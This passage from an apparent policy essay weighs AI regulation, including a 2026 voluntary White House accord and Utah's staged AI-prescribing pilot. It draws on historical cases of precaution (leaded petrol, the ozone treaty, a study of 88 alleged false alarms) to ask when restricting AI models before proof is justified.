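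AI companies have a mixed record of keeping voluntary promises. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on promises they had made to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024. The average score was 52 percent overall and 17 percent on protecting model weights from theft, where 11 companies scored zero. The researchers could count only what companies had disclosed, so some may have kept promises without publicising it, particularly on security.

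The Trump administration's voluntary accord of September 2026 had no deadlines until 3 December, when its six signatories, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, agreed to some. By 31 December each is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January each is to have minimum internal standards and to "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Microsoft and Amazon are not signatories.

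The accord is better than nothing, and companies can adopt it in weeks, whereas a law takes months or years. But a company could meet the accord's deadline by hiring an auditor, even if it gave the auditor little access. A law could require auditors to publish their findings and penalise companies that withhold evidence, without requiring a licence for each model.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

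Regulators can approve a product in stages instead of banning it until it is proven or allowing it everywhere at once. A pilot that began in Utah on 5 October 2026 lets an AI system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The state approved it in stages, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, prescriptions go out immediately and a physician reviews them afterwards. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

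The stages limit the harm from approving a bad system, while the early start limits the harm from withholding a good one. Suppose that the AI makes a serious mistake in a certain share of prescriptions, that the physicians catch every one they see, and that nobody stops the pilot:

| Share of prescriptions with a serious mistake | Chance of at least one in the first 100 | Chance of at least one in the first 500 | Mistakes that reach patients 101 to 500 |
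|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99% | Almost 100% | 20 |
| 1% | 63% | 99% | 4 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 39% | 0.4 |

The first stage would almost certainly expose a very bad system before it harmed anyone. The second would usually expose a mediocre one after a few mistakes. Neither would reliably catch a mistake that happens once in a thousand prescriptions, so the weekly checks have to continue. Physicians also miss things, especially when they have approved many good prescriptions in a row and stop looking closely.

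Utah also limited how bad a mistake could be by letting the AI choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. The list excludes isotretinoin pills, a powerful acne treatment that, like thalidomide, causes severe birth defects. A rash from the wrong cream is usually reversible, and the patient or a doctor will notice it. Licensing by stages works best when mistakes are frequent enough to measure and mild enough to tolerate during the early stages.

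Frontier models fit this design less well. The main fear is that one skilled user among millions will do something catastrophic, and the first 500 customers may all be honest. Counting customers would reveal little about that risk, so the early stages need people to try to break the safeguards. A developer could start with chosen security teams and paid attackers, move to business customers it can identify, and open the model to the public last. If someone found a serious fault, it could go back a stage, unless it had published the weights.

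The release of GPT-5.6 followed roughly this order, but without published conditions for moving to the next stage. Utah's pilot has them, so the company knows in advance when supervision will loosen. An AI licensing system could also let the developer go ahead after a deadline, such as 30 days, unless the agency gives written reasons that a court can review. Officials could still stall a model by returning its application as incomplete, as Frances Kelsey did with thalidomide, so the law should limit how often they can do this before they must go to court.

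## Dangers that were acted on too late, and how often alarms were false

Opponents of regulation cite satellites, weakened encryption and Germany's reactors because the rules went badly, so these cases cannot show how often rules go badly. Estimating that also requires evidence of governments acting too late and a count of alarms in general. In one well-documented case, American officials left leaded petrol alone for half a century despite its danger. The ozone treaty of 1987, by contrast, restricted a product before scientists had proved the harm. One study reviewed 88 alarms that critics had called false and classified only four as false.

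### Lead in petrol

In the early 1920s, General Motors wanted to stop engine "knock", which happens when petrol ignites too early. Its chemist Thomas Midgley found that a little tetraethyl lead prevented it. Alcohol also worked, and in 1921 Midgley drove a car on a 30 percent blend to promote it, but alcohol was expensive and likely to be much less profitable. General Motors and Standard Oil set up the Ethyl Corporation to sell the lead additive, choosing a name that left out the word "lead".

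*Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, by Needleman and Gee, describes early warnings about leaded petrol. In 1922 a chemistry professor told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would collect in busy streets. When the Surgeon General, who headed the service, asked the company about this, Midgley replied that the average street would probably have too little lead to detect, but admitted that nobody had done any experiments. In October 1924 five workers died of lead poisoning at a Standard Oil laboratory in New Jersey, and another 35 had severe symptoms. Managers blamed the workers' carelessness.

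In May 1925 the Surgeon General held a one-day conference on leaded petrol. Several doctors argued that the industry should have to prove the fuel safe before selling it. Industry speakers answered that nobody had shown any harm to the public, and Ethyl's president called the additive an "apparent gift of God". Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of scientists spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers. The committee found no good grounds for a ban, but it warned that longer exposure might do harm that its short study had missed, and it asked the government to continue the research. The government never did, and the industry paid for all the studies over the next 40 years.

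The committee's approval was provisional, but it had no end date and nobody was required to review it. A rule stopping sales unless the government completed a longer study might have changed the outcome, even if officials had made the same decision in 1925.

The main industry scientist, Robert Kehoe, compared workers who handled the lead additive in gasoline with others in the same factory. He found lead in both groups and concluded that it was natural and harmless. He then found lead in Mexican farmers, which seemed to confirm this. But none of the groups he compared was unexposed. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that human activity had contaminated everyone, and he and his colleagues put the lead in modern bodies at about 600 times the pre-industrial level.

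Car makers were the first to push for removing lead from petrol. In 1970 General Motors announced that it would fit catalytic converters, which lead destroys. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted a separate rule to protect health, but many specialists thought lead paint was the real danger to children and feared a campaign against petrol would distract from it, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*. The EPA issued its rule in 1973. It estimated that refiners would need an extra 30,000 barrels of oil a day, while an industry advertisement claimed the rule would waste a million. Ethyl and DuPont sued and won at first, but an appeal court upheld the rule in 1976. By 1980 refiners were using half as much lead as in 1976, and the average American's blood lead had fallen by 37 percent.

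In *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022) estimated how many Americans had each level of lead in their blood as small children, then applied the IQ loss that earlier studies in several countries had found at that level. They estimated that Americans alive in 2015 had lost 824 million IQ points to childhood lead exposure, an average of 2.6 each. Those born between 1966 and 1970 had lost an average of 5.9.

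A five-point fall in average IQ matters most at the extremes. If scores follow the usual bell curve, it raises the share of people below 70 from 2.3 to 4.8 percent.

The estimate has two weaknesses. National blood surveys began only in 1976, so McFarland and colleagues inferred earlier levels from petrol sales, and the figure of 5.9 points depends entirely on that inference. The total also includes lead from paint and pipes, which a ban on leaded petrol would not have removed. Even if petrol caused only half of the loss, that would be more than 400 million points.

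The cost to Americans of avoiding leaded petrol is less certain. About two dozen other countries were using alcohol blends or other additives by 1925, and in American military tests in 1933, a 20 percent alcohol blend performed almost as well as leaded petrol. Drivers would probably have paid more for fuel, but it is hard to imagine a price difference that would justify the harm. Needleman was not a neutral historian, since he had done leading research on lead and children and the industry had attacked him for it, but the letters and the committee's report support his account.

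### The ozone treaty of 1987

Midgley also invented chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. They aren't flammable or poisonous. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, where it blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century.

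DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, told Congress in 1987 that the science was not conclusive, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. This was true of the ozone hole, since proof that CFCs caused it came only in March 1988. Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator of the Montreal Protocol, told the Senate that the treaty had imposed substantial short-term costs to prevent "speculative future dangers". The negotiators had designed it so that governments could adjust the limits as evidence came in, as IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* explains. Once the proof arrived, governments tightened the treaty, and rich countries had almost stopped producing CFCs by 1996.

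The largest estimate of the Montreal Protocol's benefit comes from *Estimation of Skin and Ocular Damage Avoided in the United States* (Madronich, Lee-Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which used an EPA model to compare the treaty with a world without controls. It estimated that the treaty prevents 443 million cases of skin cancer and 2.3 million deaths from it among people born in the United States between 1890 and 2100. Later tightening of the treaty accounts for more than half of both figures.

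It is unrealistic to assume a world with no controls for over a century. The United States had already banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and governments would surely have done more as cancers increased. The end date also affects the estimate. A UN summary reproduced by Iowa State University puts the number of skin cancers avoided worldwide by 2060 at about 20 million, less than a twentieth of the longer-term estimate for the United States alone. Much of the difference is probably harm that would have come later, as CFCs built up.

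In the 1980s, the EPA estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, nearly all from preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if the agency had overstated the benefits a hundredfold, they would still have exceeded the cost. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, Sunstein concludes that the United States would have gained from cutting its use of ozone-depleting chemicals even if no other country had done so.

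The main dissent comes from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market campaign group. In *Doomsday Déjà vu*, Lieberman argues that campaigners greatly exaggerated the threat and that the costs were needlessly high. The limited damage since 1987 is weak evidence that the threat was exaggerated, because a successful treaty would also have limited the damage. The treaty did shift some harm to the climate, because many manufacturers switched to hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but cause warming. CFCs cause even more warming, however, so the switch slowed climate change overall, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut hydrofluorocarbons as well.

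The ozone treaty, which supporters of precaution often cite, would have passed an ordinary cost-benefit test. It is evidence that governments can act sensibly before they have proof, but not that they should do so when the cost is high.

### How the 88 cases were sorted

In 2001 the European Environment Agency published *Late lessons from early warnings*, a volume of case studies of dangers on which governments had acted too late, including asbestos and mad cow disease. The editors asked industry for examples of needless precaution but received none that they thought suitable. A second volume, published in 2013, included a chapter on the history of leaded petrol. Because the editors chose warnings that had proved right, the two volumes cannot show how many warnings were false alarms.

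To fill that gap, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, collected 88 alleged false alarms, most of them from a few books by critics of regulation. The 2013 volume includes a longer account by Hansen and Tickner, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They accepted a case only if it met two conditions:

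1. A regulator suspected a risk and took action against it, such as a ban, a limit or a warning label.
2. Later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67 percent, that the suspected risk did not exist.

They relied on reviews by international bodies where they could, then on national agencies, and on journal articles only as a last resort. This is how they classified the cases:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
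|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No regulator acted | 11 | The supposed link between the measles vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only one of several risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| The remedy carried risks of its own | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false alarms were swine flu, food irradiation and a disease of maize. Two of the four led to a restriction on a product, while swine flu and the maize disease led to unnecessary programmes. In 1976 the US government vaccinated 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came. About one in every 100,000 to 200,000 of them developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease that can kill, compared with fewer than one in a million of everyone else. That implies roughly 200 to 400 cases among the vaccinated.

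### Problems with the count

Four false alarms in 88 cases is about 5 percent, but the study's data are consistent with a much wider range. Excluding the 11 cases in which no regulator acted leaves 77. If all 32 unsettled cases also proved false, 36 of the 77 would be false alarms, or 47 percent.

Some of the unsettled cases were probably false alarms. In 1992 the FDA took silicone breast implants off general sale over fears that they caused immune and connective tissue diseases. A panel of the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government, found no convincing evidence of this in 1999, and the FDA allowed the implants back in 2006. Doctors have since linked some implants to a rare lymphoma, but that was not the danger the agency had feared.

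Restrictions can also leave it unclear whether a product is dangerous. When a government bans a product, people stop using it, and researchers lose the evidence that might have cleared it.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, argued that the study counted many highly uncertain risks as real, for instance by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as facts. One debatable entry is monosodium glutamate, a flavouring that the FDA classes as generally recognised as safe. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but are confident that few of those cases would be false alarms.

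A larger problem is that a restriction may not be worthwhile even when the risk is real. Reactors can melt down, so the study did not count measures against nuclear power as false alarms. Yet the German closures probably caused more deaths than they prevented. The study also excluded cases in which the remedy created its own risks, because it was testing whether the original danger existed. An estimate of how often regulation does more harm than good would need to include those cases.

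The list also omits inventions that never appeared, such as Peltzman's missing medicines and the apps that developers never launched under Europe's privacy law.

The researchers had a view on the question they were testing, and one of them, Tickner, attended the 1998 Wingspread meeting on the precautionary principle. But critics had chosen the cases to show that regulators overreact. Because so many of the cases involved real risks, they are fair evidence against the critics, but they are a poor guide to how often ordinary regulation is mistaken.

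### From chemicals to AI

None of the 88 cases concerns AI or any other software, so the study doesn't show that an alarm about AI has a 5 percent chance of being false. Chemicals also differ from AI models in ways that affect the count of false alarms. Toxicologists can give a chemical to rats and measure the dose that harms them, and a banned additive usually has a substitute that does the same job. A test of an AI model may be out of date within months, and people can use the same ability for defence or attack.

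The frequency of false alarms would not settle the matter even if someone knew it. What matters is how it compares with the cost of each mistake. A restriction breaks even when the chance that the danger is real equals:

cost if the alarm is false ÷ (cost if it is false + net gain if it is true)

To break even on the imaginary weedkiller ban, officials would need to be right about 20 percent of the time, or 510 ÷ (510 + 2,100). If a false alarm cost as much as preventing a real danger saved, they would need to be right half the time.

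Whether a mistake can be undone matters as much as how often it happens. Hansen and Tickner suggest that false alarms may do shorter-lived damage than missed dangers, because governments can quickly detect over-regulation. Swine flu fits this pattern, since officials knew within a winter that no epidemic had come, but food irradiation does not. After concerns arose in the late 1960s, the FDA approved no new uses for about 20 years, according to the study, and many shoppers still distrusted the method when approvals resumed.

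Even a short false alarm can do permanent harm. In 1976 one government adviser suggested making the swine flu vaccine and storing it until the disease spread. Waiting might have led to more deaths in a real epidemic, because distribution takes time, but it would have avoided irreversible injections if the disease did not spread.

Governments can make both kinds of mistake with AI. Washington could lift its order against Claude Fable 5, but nobody can recall a model once its weights are published. The argument for restricting a model before there is proof is therefore strongest when a developer wants to release the weights and the model has dangerous abilities that no available model has. It usually makes more sense to allow and monitor a hosted chatbot whose faults users would notice quickly.

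If chatbots gradually weakened children's ability to learn, no single family could prove it, and the companies would hold most of the data on children's use of chatbots, much as the Ethyl Corporation and its partners controlled the research on lead. A government that allows a product that might cause slow harm should therefore pay for independent studies from the start and set a date to reconsider its decision.
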